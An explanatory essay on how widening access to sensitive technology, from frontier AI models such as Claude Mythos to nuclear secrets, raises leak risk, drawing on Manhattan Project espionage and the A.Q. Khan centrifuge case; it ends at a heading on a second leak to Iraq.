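# Leaks and the Spread of Sensitive Technology as Access Widens

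## What does it mean for access to widen, and what counts as a leak?

A sensitive technology is one whose holders restrict access to it because others could do great harm with it. Nuclear weapon designs are the classic example, and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are a more recent one. Holders seldom keep such technology entirely to themselves. States share it with allies, and companies share it with suppliers and outside testers, usually for good reasons. But anyone who receives it can also lose it, sell it or talk about it. If a developer or a state shares a dangerous technology with ten more parties, how much more likely is it to reach someone who was not meant to have it?

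Governments and companies already argue over this. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any then publicly available, and let certain big American companies use it first. The program, Project Glasswing, let them look for weaknesses in their own and open-source software while other firms and independent researchers had no access, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 companies, for a total of around 120 organizations, and the White House objected on security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic replied that it was in talks with the government about "bringing additional parties in", according to Axios' *Washington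 has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

To judge who was right, we would need to know how much risk 70 more organizations add, but the literature mostly covers only whether risk rises. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI models) should tell their foreign counterparts, and states without qualification that sharing with more actors makes a leak more probable. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) says only that the risk *can* rise as more people gain access, and adds that the source of a leak also becomes harder to find. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, expect the risk of theft to grow with the number of employees and contractors who work with a technique.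 It is hard to dispute that risk rises with access, all else being equal, since each added person could leak. The increase could be anything from negligible to decisive, depending on who gains access and what they receive.

### The terms

The *circle of access* is everyone authorized to see, hold or use a sensitive technology. Access widens when the holder brings more people, firms or states into it. A person inside the circle is an *insider*. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also counts anyone who had access or knowledge in the past, which is sensible because people keep what they know after their access ends. The probability that one insider leaks in one year is the *per-person leak rate*, or *p*. If *p* were small and the same for everyone, ten newcomers would add roughly ten times *p* to the yearly risk, but newcomers may differ from the people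 already inside.

A *leak* occurs when protected information, files or use passes to someone outside the circle, whether by intent, carelessness or theft. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, likewise covers both intentional and unintentional disclosure to unauthorized persons, and CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) lists complacent acts beside malicious ones. The term covers both a spy and a careless engineer because the outsider ends up with the same file either way. The word *use* matters particularly for AI. If an employee at a Glasswing firm lent a login to a friend, Mythos would have leaked even though no file had moved.

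An owner who publishes a technology has not leaked it. A trained AI model consists of a file of learned numbers, called the *model weights*, and anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable computers. A developer who posts the weights for anyone to download has released an *open-weight model*, and everyone is then allowed access to the weights.

Leaks and publication are both forms of *diffusion*, the spread of a capability to new holders by any route. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a research series by Ben Cottier, lists publication, replication, theft and the leaking of information among the ways AI models and methods spread. In *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier treats independent discovery separately, because the discoverer doesn't acquire the capability from anyone else. To study who ends up with a capability,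 it is more convenient to count independent discovery as diffusion too, although secrecy cannot stop it.

### What a newcomer receives

The number of people with access is a poor measure of how far access has widened, because people in the same group can have very different kinds of access. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) gives the example of a company that gives a government safety institute the model's weights, lets trusted researchers adjust the model remotely, and offers the public a chat window. A new participant may receive general knowledge, copies of files or designs, the ability to use the technology through an interface, or a vote.

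**General knowledge** is what people can remember and take elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a rival who had learned the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgments of its answers) before its inventors published it. The rival would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards. Such ideas can leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party, so they cannot be confined to a server. They are also of little use without the computers, data and engineers to act on them. Much of what good engineers know is *tacit knowledge*, skill gained by practice that documents do not convey, so someone who steals a written recipe may well get less from it than they hoped.

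Some knowledge is safe to share by default. Thurnherr includes definitions of an "AI incident" and testing standards in this class, but would withhold model weights and reports of break-ins at AI companies from a broad network. Detailed test methods fall in between, because a procedure for finding out whether a model can do something dangerous is also a procedure for getting the model to do it.

**Copy access** means holding the weights, designs or documents themselves. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that the donor cannot later take the information back and that the recipient can easily pass it on. Developers lose almost all control over weights that are available for public download. Websites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that motivated actors can still find copies that others have stored or reposted.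 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never reverse the release.

Shevlane thinks an owner can't hand over most of the files and keep back only the dangerous part. People who know enough to use a technology well generally know enough to misuse it. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive. Microsoft researchers released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users then either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot.

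**Interface access** means using a model that stays on its owner's computers, so the owner can log use and withdraw access. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. OpenAI offered its GPT-3 models this way, approving users and forbidding some uses, such as spam. Users never receive the model file, so they can't forward it and no one can steal it from them. The remaining risks are misuse, borrowed accounts, and *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. An owner can limit distillation by capping queries, though a cap also limits honest customers.

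**A vote** here means *decision rights*, the authority to vote on, veto or set rules for a technology, with or without access to it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a treaty-based body to develop advanced AI, argues that states would have reason to join even if they never saw the consortium's internal research, because they would share in the economic benefits and the added safety. People can also have access without decision rights. Shevlane points out that people who download a model are free to use it as they like but gain no power over how others use it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) likewise finds that giving models away does little to increase the wider public's influence over decisions about AI. A democratic decision may well restrict access, and *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that such a decision should take precedence over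 wider use.

A vote transfers no capability by itself, but the information given to voters can leak. A state deciding whether a new model is safe to release will ask for the test results, and Thurnherr places those results in the most sensitive class when an institute shares them before release.

### Three routes from wider access to a leak

*A new insider discloses.* After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many in Washington concluded that US agencies had held relevant information in separate "stovepipes" (The Washington Times, 2010). A 2004 law required them to share information. The State Department's Net-Centric Diplomacy database was created in 2006 and connected to a huge Defense Department network for secret material (The Foreign Service Journal, 2011). Chelsea Manning, an Army private with access to that network, copied diplomatic cables in bulk and gave them to WikiLeaks.

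*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a single compromised insider could carry off years of AI research in minutes. Holders of sensitive technology have two standard defenses. One is to keep the number of people with access small, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats as the first line of defense for model weights. Only people who need access get it, and only for as long as they need it. The other is *compartmentalization*, which divides a secret so that each insider learns only the part needed for their work. This limits what each person can leak, though it doesn't reduce the number of people who could leak something.

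*A new site or supplier is easier to break into.* This kind of leak doesn't require a disloyal insider. *F-35 stealth fighter data stolen in Australia defence hack* (2017) reports that hackers broke into a 50-person Australian aerospace subcontractor in July 2016 and took about 30 gigabytes of restricted data, including material on the F-35 fighter. Australia's cybersecurity agency learned of the breach only in November. An intruder who wants one copy of a design can choose which holder to attack, so the risk depends heavily on the worst-defended holder. Adding one holder with poor passwords may therefore increase the risk more than adding nine well-guarded ones.

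*A recipient passes the material on.* A firm or government that holds its own copy may share it with partners, customers or allies as a matter of policy. Individuals can also pass material on. The best-known AI case is the 2023 leak of LLaMA, whose weights Meta had sent to approved researchers. The original holder may no longer know how many people have the material. This risk applies mainly to copies and knowledge, because they can be forwarded. A company with interface access can lend out its account, but the technology's owner can notice and shut the account down.

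### Why "access widened, then a leak followed" proves little

A leak that follows a widening of access may not have been caused by it, because the leaker may have had access from the start. In the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program to build the atomic bomb, at least one Soviet spy arrived with the British, while others were Americans the project itself had taken on.

The technology may also have been about to spread anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues speak of an insight's "shelf life", which ends when the field moves past it or someone else discovers it. They also report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, so latecomers needed less and less of it to reach that level on their own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year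 ahead of the best open-weight ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months. On those figures, stealing the best model gives a head start of months, at least in the abilities that standard tests measure. Months can still matter a great deal if the stolen model can break into software that defenders have not yet repaired.

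Secrets that were kept are harder to study than those that leaked. A leak can lead to a trial, an inquiry and several books, whereas a secret that forty firms shared and kept leaves nothing to write about. Anyone who collects famous leaks and counts the participants will find large circles but learn very little about *p*, because the collection omits the large circles that kept their secrets. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this could mean that no theft occurred, that victims failed to notice, or that they chose not to tell.

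Holders also do not choose participants at random. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* acknowledges this about Project Glasswing. A careful holder presumably admits the most trustworthy applicants first, so a clean record with the first 50 firms is weak evidence about the next 70. The timing of expansion creates a bias in the other direction. Holders tend to widen access when a technology starts to matter, which is also when spies take an interest, so leaks would become more frequent even if the new members were blameless.

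### Four tests for each case

None of this makes historical cases useless. It means asking the same things of each:

1. **Who leaked?** An unidentified leaker leaves the remaining answers partly guesswork.
2. **Did the widening admit them?** If the leaker, or the site that thieves broke into, already belonged to the circle, the case is no evidence against widening it.
3. **What did they take?** Knowledge, copies and borrowed use differ in how far they travel and in whether the owner can cut them off.
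4. **What did it change?** The comparison is with what the recipient would otherwise have had, and when.

These questions can be answered for the diplomatic cables, a well-documented case. The leaker was Manning, whom a court-martial convicted in 2013. The widening mattered because it opened the cables to users of a military network, and she later became one through her Army job. She copied the cables in bulk, and nobody could recall the copies. No state gained a weapon, but Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's undersecretary for management, told senators of a "chilling effect" on foreign governments' willingness to share information, as Serbu reported for Federal News Network.

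The State Department stopped supplying the database from which the cables had leaked, but it did not reduce its readership in general. It testified that it sent material to more than 65 agencies according to each one's needs and was committed to continuing, and Kennedy said it was sharing at the same rate as before the leak.

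## How did Soviet spies get inside the Manhattan Project?

The diplomatic cables had one leaker, while the Manhattan Project had at least four spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and several more at other sites. One of these four came to Los Alamos with the British and the other three through ordinary wartime recruitment, so the case is useful as evidence about widening access only if we consider the spies separately and know how many people had access and how the Army tried to divide it.

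### Groves's compartments

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". According to a history of American counterintelligence by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, the Army limited workers' knowledge to what their jobs required. They worked in small teams that could neither inspect nor discuss other teams' work. The Army also split up the blueprints of the production plants so that nobody's share revealed much about the whole. It told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and it spread orders for raw materials over several firms so that none could easily work out what the materials were for.

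Sites generally needed a written agreement before they could exchange data. In June 1943 Groves met J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, the head of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which was working out how to produce plutonium. They agreed that the two laboratories would share only information that benefited the work at both, and nothing about production reactors, weapons or timetables. The agreement named the people who could take part, and the most sensitive questions could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader traveled to Chicago.

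Groves applied the rule even to Congress, until the project grew too expensive to hide in the Army's budget. In 1944 the War Department briefed seven senior members, who helped keep nearly all their colleagues from learning what they were funding.

Many scientists hated compartmentalization. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the project could have had bomb material from uranium eighteen months earlier, but "the two two's were in a different compartment". Another physicist, Edward Condon, left Los Alamos after a month, partly because of the policy. Nobody can test Szilard's estimate, and Groves believed the opposite, that compartments sped up the work by making people stick to their own tasks. James Franck, who also disliked the policy, may have had the fairest view. He conceded in September 1945 that the officers had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but added that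 the project had lost talent and time because of it.

### Why Los Alamos was an exception

At Los Alamos, Groves accepted a looser rule. Hawkins (1961) explains in *Manhattan District History*, the official account of the laboratory, that Oppenheimer and his staff argued for open discussion on practical grounds. Physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers had to solve problems together, many of which they could not anticipate until the work was well under way. Nobody could therefore say in advance who would need what information, which made it impractical to divide information by need. The bomb also had to be ready by the time the plants had made enough material for it. Many recruits had also seen compartments get in the way of other war research they had worked on.

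The scientific staff could talk freely inside the laboratory. The best-known result was a weekly colloquium, where scientists from different divisions heard about each other's problems. Groves considered it a security risk but tolerated it.

In exchange, the scientists accepted isolation. The Army chose a mesa about 40 miles by road from Santa Fe, fenced the whole community, and put a second fence around the technical area inside it. Oppenheimer, rather than an Army officer, was in charge of security policy in the laboratory, so the military would not control what scientists told one another.

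This bargain relied heavily on the outer fence, but people still went on leave. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, recorded in 2017, the historian describes how three of the Los Alamos spies made or renewed contact with the Soviets. Theodore Hall sought out Soviet intelligence while visiting his family. David Greenglass completed his recruitment on leave in New York. Klaus Fuchs, whom the Soviets had lost track of, got back in touch while visiting his sister.

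### How many people were inside

The project had 125,310 employees at its peak in mid-1944 (Wellerstein, 2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*). Turnover was high, so total hires came to about 610,000 by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people had worked on it by August 1945.

Most of the project's workers built or ran the huge plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, and knew only about the valve, dial or stretch of concrete they worked on. There is no good count of those who knew the project's purpose, but they were far fewer. Even Hall, a physicist, learned it only when he arrived at Los Alamos.

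For this reason Los Alamos is the better place to count, though its headcount is hard to establish. The employment chart that Wellerstein reproduces shows a couple of thousand people at most in New Mexico. But the chart comes from the Manhattan District's volume on personnel, which leaves Los Alamos to a separate book, and it counts only contractors' employees. It therefore omits the soldiers of the Army's Special Engineer Detachment, which supplied the project with drafted engineers, scientists and machinists. Nearly 475 of them were at Los Alamos by the end of 1943, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to a history from Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, there were more than 1,800 by September 1945, and 42 percent of the laboratory's workforce was in uniform at the height of the war effort.

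If the 1,800 soldiers made up nearly all of the 42 percent, the workforce was about 4,300. Adding the soldiers to Wellerstein's couple of thousand contractors gives just under 4,000. Neither total is exact, because the figures may refer to different months and other Army personnel also worked in the laboratory. Still, roughly 4,000 at the end of the war is a much better estimate than 2,000. The whole town, including families, had more than 8,000 residents by late 1945. Two of the spies were soldiers, so a count without the soldiers would also miss them.

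### Fuchs and the British mission

Britain began its bomb program more than a year before the United States, and in 1942 its analysis of how a bomb would work was somewhat ahead. By that summer, Oppenheimer's group in Berkeley was using British results. Hawkins lists Fuchs among the theorists who produced them, so Fuchs's work was helping the Americans before they admitted him to their project. In the fall of 1943, President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill discussed closer cooperation, and a joint committee in Washington then decided to move many British scientists into American laboratories. The first two reached Los Alamos that December.

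The British mission to Los Alamos had 21 people, not counting consultants and its first chief, James Chadwick. At first it was unclear whether they would work under Chadwick on problems he chose or join existing groups. They did the latter, eventually in nearly every division. For Fuchs, this may have mattered as much as being admitted at all. A separate British team could have been kept apart from the laboratory's other work, but Fuchs worked on theory alongside the Americans and wrote reports with his division leader, Hans Bethe. The laboratory's historians, Carr and McGehee (2021), judge in *The fourth atomic spy* that he knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates.

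The United States relied on Britain to vet the scientists it sent to the Manhattan Project. Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had cleared them, and did not investigate Fuchs himself. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) recounts that Fuchs was a refugee from Germany, where he had been a Communist student during the rise of the Nazis. His politics there had been no secret, and by the time he crossed the Atlantic he was already a Soviet source. Haynes dates both his entry into the British project and his approach to Soviet intelligence to 1943, but the first date must be too late if Berkeley was using his results in the summer of 1942.

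Fuchs started in New York, working on a method of separating the kind of uranium a bomb needs. In February 1944 he met Harry Gold, an American chemist who carried material for the Soviets. Contact then lapsed for some months because Fuchs had moved to Los Alamos and the Soviets did not know where he was. From June 1945 he handed over a substantial part of what he had learned there about the bomb, and he went on spying after he returned to Britain.

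American codebreakers found references to Klaus Fuchs in Soviet cables several years after the war. The cables used cover names, but the FBI identified him quickly because few senior scientists had worked first at Columbia University in New York and then at Los Alamos. He confessed to British investigators in January 1950 and spent nearly a decade in prison.

### Three who came through ordinary recruitment

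Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18, and his professors recommended him to the project. He was a Communist, but that seems not to have prevented his hiring. Soviet intelligence had no part in getting him the job. In the fall of 1944, aged 19, he volunteered to spy for the Soviets, though he had some trouble finding a contact. He was a junior scientist on the plutonium bomb and gave them information about it. His college roommate made the first courier trip.

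By the 1950s the FBI had a fairly good idea of what Hall had done, but it never had enough evidence for a solid case, and the government never charged him. The public learned of it only about two years before his death. Wellerstein places Hall's motive somewhere between ideology and ego. Most of the evidence for his motive is what he said half a century later, which is a weak guide to what he was thinking at 19.

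David Greenglass was a machinist whom the Army drafted and happened to post to Los Alamos with an engineering detachment. He machined models of parts for the implosion system, the explosive assembly around the plutonium. His wife Ruth told his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and Ethel's husband Julius that Greenglass was working on a big secret project in New Mexico. Julius, who ran a Soviet industrial spy network, guessed which project it was. He couldn't visit Greenglass himself, Haynes says, because Army counterintelligence already knew him as a Communist. Ruth went instead, since an ordinary soldier's wife could visit without attracting attention, and Greenglass kept his job.

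Greenglass was caught because he shared a courier with Fuchs. The KGB (to use the later name of the main Soviet intelligence service) normally tried to keep its agents apart, but it was short of couriers and sent Gold to collect from both men on one trip. After Fuchs confessed in 1950, the FBI found a map of Santa Fe in Gold's home, and Gold told them about a soldier in an Albuquerque apartment. That led the FBI easily to Greenglass, and then to the Rosenbergs. Hall had used a different courier, so Gold's testimony could not implicate him.

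Oscar Seborer joined the Army in 1942, studied electrical engineering at Ohio State University, and reached Los Alamos in December 1944 by way of Oak Ridge. His group built the firing circuits that set off the implosion bomb's detonators. He also helped prepare the first nuclear test, and its director asked for him back because he was "extremely valuable". The laboratory's historians think he knew a good deal about the firing circuit and probably something about how the bomb was assembled. They infer this from his postings, which are much better evidence of what he could have passed on than of what he did pass on.

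In 1955 an informant led the FBI to Seborer, who had already emigrated to the Soviet Union. His name stayed in classified files until Haynes and another historian, Harvey Klehr, published it in 2019. *The New York Times* then reported that he had most likely known more than the other three spies. Carr (2020) went through the laboratory's records for *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* and disagrees. It is hard to see how Seborer, a technician, could have known more than Fuchs, who was writing papers with Bethe.

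Four is therefore a minimum. In the 2017 interview, before Seborer's name was public, Haynes said that some cover names in the decrypted cables had still not been matched to real people, and that far less had come out about the operations of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, than about the KGB's.

### Other sites, and Britain and Canada

George Koval took perhaps the strangest route into the Manhattan Project. Born in America, he moved to the Soviet Union with his Communist parents in the early 1930s, earned an engineering degree in Moscow, and returned to the United States as a GRU agent under his own name. The US Army drafted him, and he left the Moscow degree off his Army papers. The Army noticed his high test scores, trained him in engineering again, and assigned him to radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later in Ohio. The FBI learned about him only years later.

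Russell McNutt, a civil engineer and Communist, took a job at Julius Rosenberg's urging with Kellex, the contractor that designed a vast uranium plant at Oak Ridge. His employer and the KGB both wanted him to move to the site. He declined, mainly because he had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York, so he could give the Soviets only what he saw at the design office and on visits.

In Britain, John Cairncross was private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister who chaired the committee supervising the British program. Cairncross passed the Soviets the reports Hankey received. In Canada, the British physicist Alan Nunn May gave the Soviets information and small samples of uranium from his work at the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, exposed May when he defected in Ottawa in September 1945.

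Cairncross and Nunn May could spy on the Manhattan Project without working at Los Alamos. Haynes says that for a couple of years Moscow learned more about the project from Britain than from its agents in the United States, because the British and American governments were exchanging information.

### What the investigators caught

Security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information after September 1943 and took corrective action in more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. The figures come from the *Manhattan District History*, a 36-volume internal account that Groves commissioned in late 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History* page. The volume on intelligence and security, which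 contains the figures, became public in 2014.

Most of the leaks were due to carelessness. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF: A Secrecy Sieve* describes a secretary at Oak Ridge who lost her job after she left a letter to her uncle on a bus. She had written that the war would soon end once "the product" was finished. The article also describes a contractor who left a classified file at a New York train station. Investigators also traced sermons by Southern clergymen on the energy in uranium to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

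Accounts disagree about how much spying the investigators found. *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (Batvinis, 2014) reprints a *New York Times* article that refers to "100 confirmed cases of espionage". ODNI says that investigations turned up about one hundred "instances". But FAS quotes the *Manhattan District History* as listing "approximately 100 suspected espionage cases", along with 200 suspected sabotage cases. The official history is the closest of these sources to the investigators, so the hundred cases were suspected rather than confirmed. Using the figure as a count of spies will overstate the leak rate by a large and unknown factor.

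The same volume states that prompt action had stopped "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information", which was badly wrong. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, found that line on a page the government had overlooked. According to Wellerstein, Groves's security forces tapped phones and read mail but caught no spy at Los Alamos. ODNI says project agents learned of the Los Alamos espionage in late summer 1945, but that is hard to reconcile with confessions and arrests that came only in 1950.

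Investigators did better at Berkeley and Chicago. At Berkeley, the physicist Joseph Weinberg offered his help to Steve Nelson, a Communist Party organizer, without knowing that the FBI had bugged Nelson's house. In Chicago, the FBI followed a GRU officer and saw him meet Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the Metallurgical Laboratory. Weinberg lost his place on the project. Hiskey held a reserve commission, so the Army called him up and posted him to a remote part of Canada. Officers then confiscated highly classified papers from the baggage of a dismissed Chicago worker whom the Army had posted to Canada, presumably Hiskey.

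The security service would act on suspicion alone because it wanted to stop the leaks more than it wanted convictions, so it may have punished innocent people. Martin Kamen, a Berkeley chemist, lost his job after having lunch with a KGB officer posing as a Soviet diplomat. Kamen said they had only discussed nuclear medicine, and Haynes accepts that this may be true.

In each of these cases, investigators caught insiders who approached a known Communist official or Soviet officer they were already watching. A courier such as Gold was useful because nobody was watching him. The FBI came across Gold in other inquiries but didn't link him to the bomb until 1950. American counterintelligence was also most concerned with Germany and ranked the Soviet Union fourth, behind Japan and Italy.

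Investigators also misdirected their suspicion of insiders. They were most alarmed by Oppenheimer, whose wife and brother were former Communists. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Groves ordered his clearance anyway, "irrespective of the information" against him, because the project could not do without him. As far as anyone knows, Oppenheimer turned down every Soviet approach, while the spies Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer went on working.

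### Did admitting the British cause the leak?

The agreement with Britain put Fuchs in Los Alamos, where he was by most accounts the most damaging spy. If the British had stayed at home, he would probably have kept spying on their program and seen whatever the Americans sent over. But the Americans probably would not have sent the details of the implosion bomb, since they had been using compartmentalization as an excuse to withhold information from the British before the two governments settled their terms.

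The other three would have been at Los Alamos regardless. Hall and Greenglass both worked on the plutonium bomb, so Moscow would still have learned about it, in less depth and with less confidence. A government with one source has to worry that he is exaggerating or working for the other side. With a senior theorist, a junior physicist and a machinist, the KGB could check each one's reports against the others'. Haynes thinks espionage saved the Soviets a great deal of time and money, but all the sources contributed to that saving, and the British mission accounts for only one of those three.

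The spy counts are weak evidence that allies are far riskier than a country's own recruits. There was one known spy among the 21 people in the British mission and three among some 4,000 others, but if Britain had chosen another theorist in place of Fuchs, the mission would, as far as is known, have had no spies. The comparison also leaves out what the British contributed. The mission and its consultants improved the design of the implosion bomb, British scientists worked in nearly every part of the laboratory, and Fuchs himself did useful work for the project.

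Compartmentalization seems to have limited what the technicians could learn. Greenglass saw the parts he machined, Seborer saw circuits and test equipment, and in New York McNutt saw one plant's designs. It did little to stop Fuchs, whose job was to understand how the pieces fit together. Stricter rules could have kept some of that knowledge from him, but they would have slowed the work, which Groves had decided not to accept at Los Alamos. Compartmentalization also protects less when several people leak to the same recipient, who can combine what they provide.

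As far as anyone knows, the Axis powers got nothing from the project. In early 1944 its leaders reported that they had found no Axis espionage against it, only "suspicious indications", and historians have not found a successful German penetration since. Compartmentalization probably deserves little credit for this, because German spying in wartime America was inept. The FBI took over one German agent's radio station and controlled what it sent to Berlin.

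Germany also lacked the many sympathizers that the Soviet Union had among the people the project needed to hire. From 1941 to 1943, the KGB tried and failed to recruit the eminent scientists on its list. Much of its later success came from volunteers, such as Fuchs and Hall, and from people brought in by a relative or fellow Communist. So the leak rate per person at Los Alamos depended on which country would receive the secrets. The same group of people leaked repeatedly to the Soviet Union and, as far as anyone has discovered, never to Germany or Japan.

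## What spread when countries shared nuclear technology?

The British scientists at Los Alamos joined an American project, but Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany came closer to joint ownership in 1970, when they agreed to pool their work on the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. They soon set up a company, URENCO, to sell enriched uranium to power stations. Within six years of the agreement, an employee of a Dutch subcontractor had taken centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

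Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. Engineers link thousands of machines so that each passes the enriched gas to the next. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235 and a bomb needs about 90 percent, but the same machines can produce either. The hard part is building machines that survive the spinning. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, notes that the cylinders spin at about 300 meters per second and that inexperienced engineers often lose control and crash them.

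The partnership succeeded commercially. By the end of 2012, URENCO had plants in all three partner countries and in New Mexico, and held nearly 30 percent of the world market, according to Carnegie Endowment (2013).

### What Khan saw

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that developed centrifuge parts for URENCO's Dutch partner. The Dutch security service cleared him for limited work only. It checked him only lightly, partly because his wife spoke Dutch and he said he wanted to become a Dutch citizen.

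FDO and the Almelo plant, URENCO's Dutch site, did not hold Khan to those limits. He visited Almelo within days of starting, although his clearance did not cover it. In late 1974 the plant needed someone to translate German design documents into Dutch. Khan knew both languages, so the plant let him spend 16 days in the building that housed the most secret work, where he read about the G-2, an advanced German machine. Frits Veerman, a colleague who shared his office, later saw centrifuge drawings lying about in Khan's house.

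Dutch officials investigated in 1979 and concluded in a secret report that Khan had been able to gather all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch archive on nuclear power. This probably included the 4-M, then a very advanced design. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, lists three other models that earlier accounts said he stole: the G-2, CNOR and SNOR. He also knew which firms made the parts, which may have been as useful to Pakistan as the drawings.

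### The warnings

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. That September, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered to help build a bomb using enriched uranium. Veerman reported his suspicions to his superiors, who told him to keep quiet, and he eventually lost his job. By October 1975 the authorities were worried enough to have FDO move Khan away from centrifuge work. He left for Pakistan that December, supposedly on vacation, and resigned from there.

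Ruud Lubbers said in 2005 that, when he was Dutch economics minister, the authorities considered arresting Khan, but the CIA asked them to let him go so that it could watch him. The claim rests mainly on Lubbers's memory. If he was right, the authorities noticed the warning and took the risk of having Khan watched instead of arresting him.

Dutch companies kept supplying Khan after he left the Netherlands. A US cable published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, describes how a law student in Tilburg identified Van Doorne's Transmissie as the firm that in 1976 had sent Pakistan 6,200 steel tubes suitable for centrifuges. The student said the firm had no export license.

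URENCO's other owners learned of the problem late. In January 1980 Tam Dalyell, a British member of parliament, asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain about the breach, according to Hansard (1980), the record of British parliamentary debates. Thatcher replied that a confidential Dutch report examined how far Dutch officials had understood what Khan was doing. By then the three countries' joint committee had agreed to monitor its security rules more closely and to require regular reports from each country's security authorities (Hansard, 1979).

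The Dutch parliament received a heavily edited version of the report in February 1980. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, the investigators said in it that they could not establish beyond dispute that Khan had deliberately kept secret data or given it to a foreign power. The published version did not mention the 4-M, and the public learned about it only in 2005, when a Dutch radio program obtained the secret version. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of attempting to obtain secrets, because he had written to former colleagues from Pakistan with technical questions. An appeals court overturned the verdict two years later because he had never properly received the summons.

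### Pakistan becomes a supplier

Khan ran Pakistan's enrichment program and bought parts for it from firms across Europe. Pakistan started with centrifuges based on the CNOR design but dropped it for the G-2 around 1985, according to Western officials cited by Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear weapons. Khan then began selling enrichment equipment. He had older machines to spare and a network of suppliers and middlemen who knew how to get parts past export controls.

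Iran was the first recipient, getting parts and drawings for an older type of centrifuge in the late 1980s. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that it later had some 920 centrifuges with aluminum rotors. Libya first bought parts for at least 220 similar machines. From 2000 it sought a more advanced type with steel rotors, based on a second-generation URENCO design, and ordered parts for 10,000 of them. Those parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, but Libya never built a working enrichment plant with them. North Korea also received enrichment technology.

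Libya also received a bomb design. China had given Pakistan one in the early 1980s, along with highly enriched uranium, so Khan's customers could benefit from Chinese secrets as well as those from Almelo. Neither China nor the three URENCO countries had any say in the sale.

The network collapsed in late 2003, when Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya, and Libya gave up its program. Khan confessed in February 2004 to selling to all three countries between 1986 and 1993, according to Kernenergie in Nederland. The end date cannot be right, since Libya was still placing orders in 2000. The Pakistani government put Khan under house arrest, which also kept American and international investigators from questioning him.

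It is still unclear how much Pakistan's leaders knew about Khan's transfers. Khan took sole responsibility in a confession that he later withdrew, and Kroenig treats the transfers as Pakistani state assistance that Khan helped to deliver. If the government approved them, Pakistan was sharing technology it held, much as China had shared with Pakistan. For URENCO's owners, the transfers were leaks whether or not Pakistan's government approved them.

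### A second leak, to Iraq

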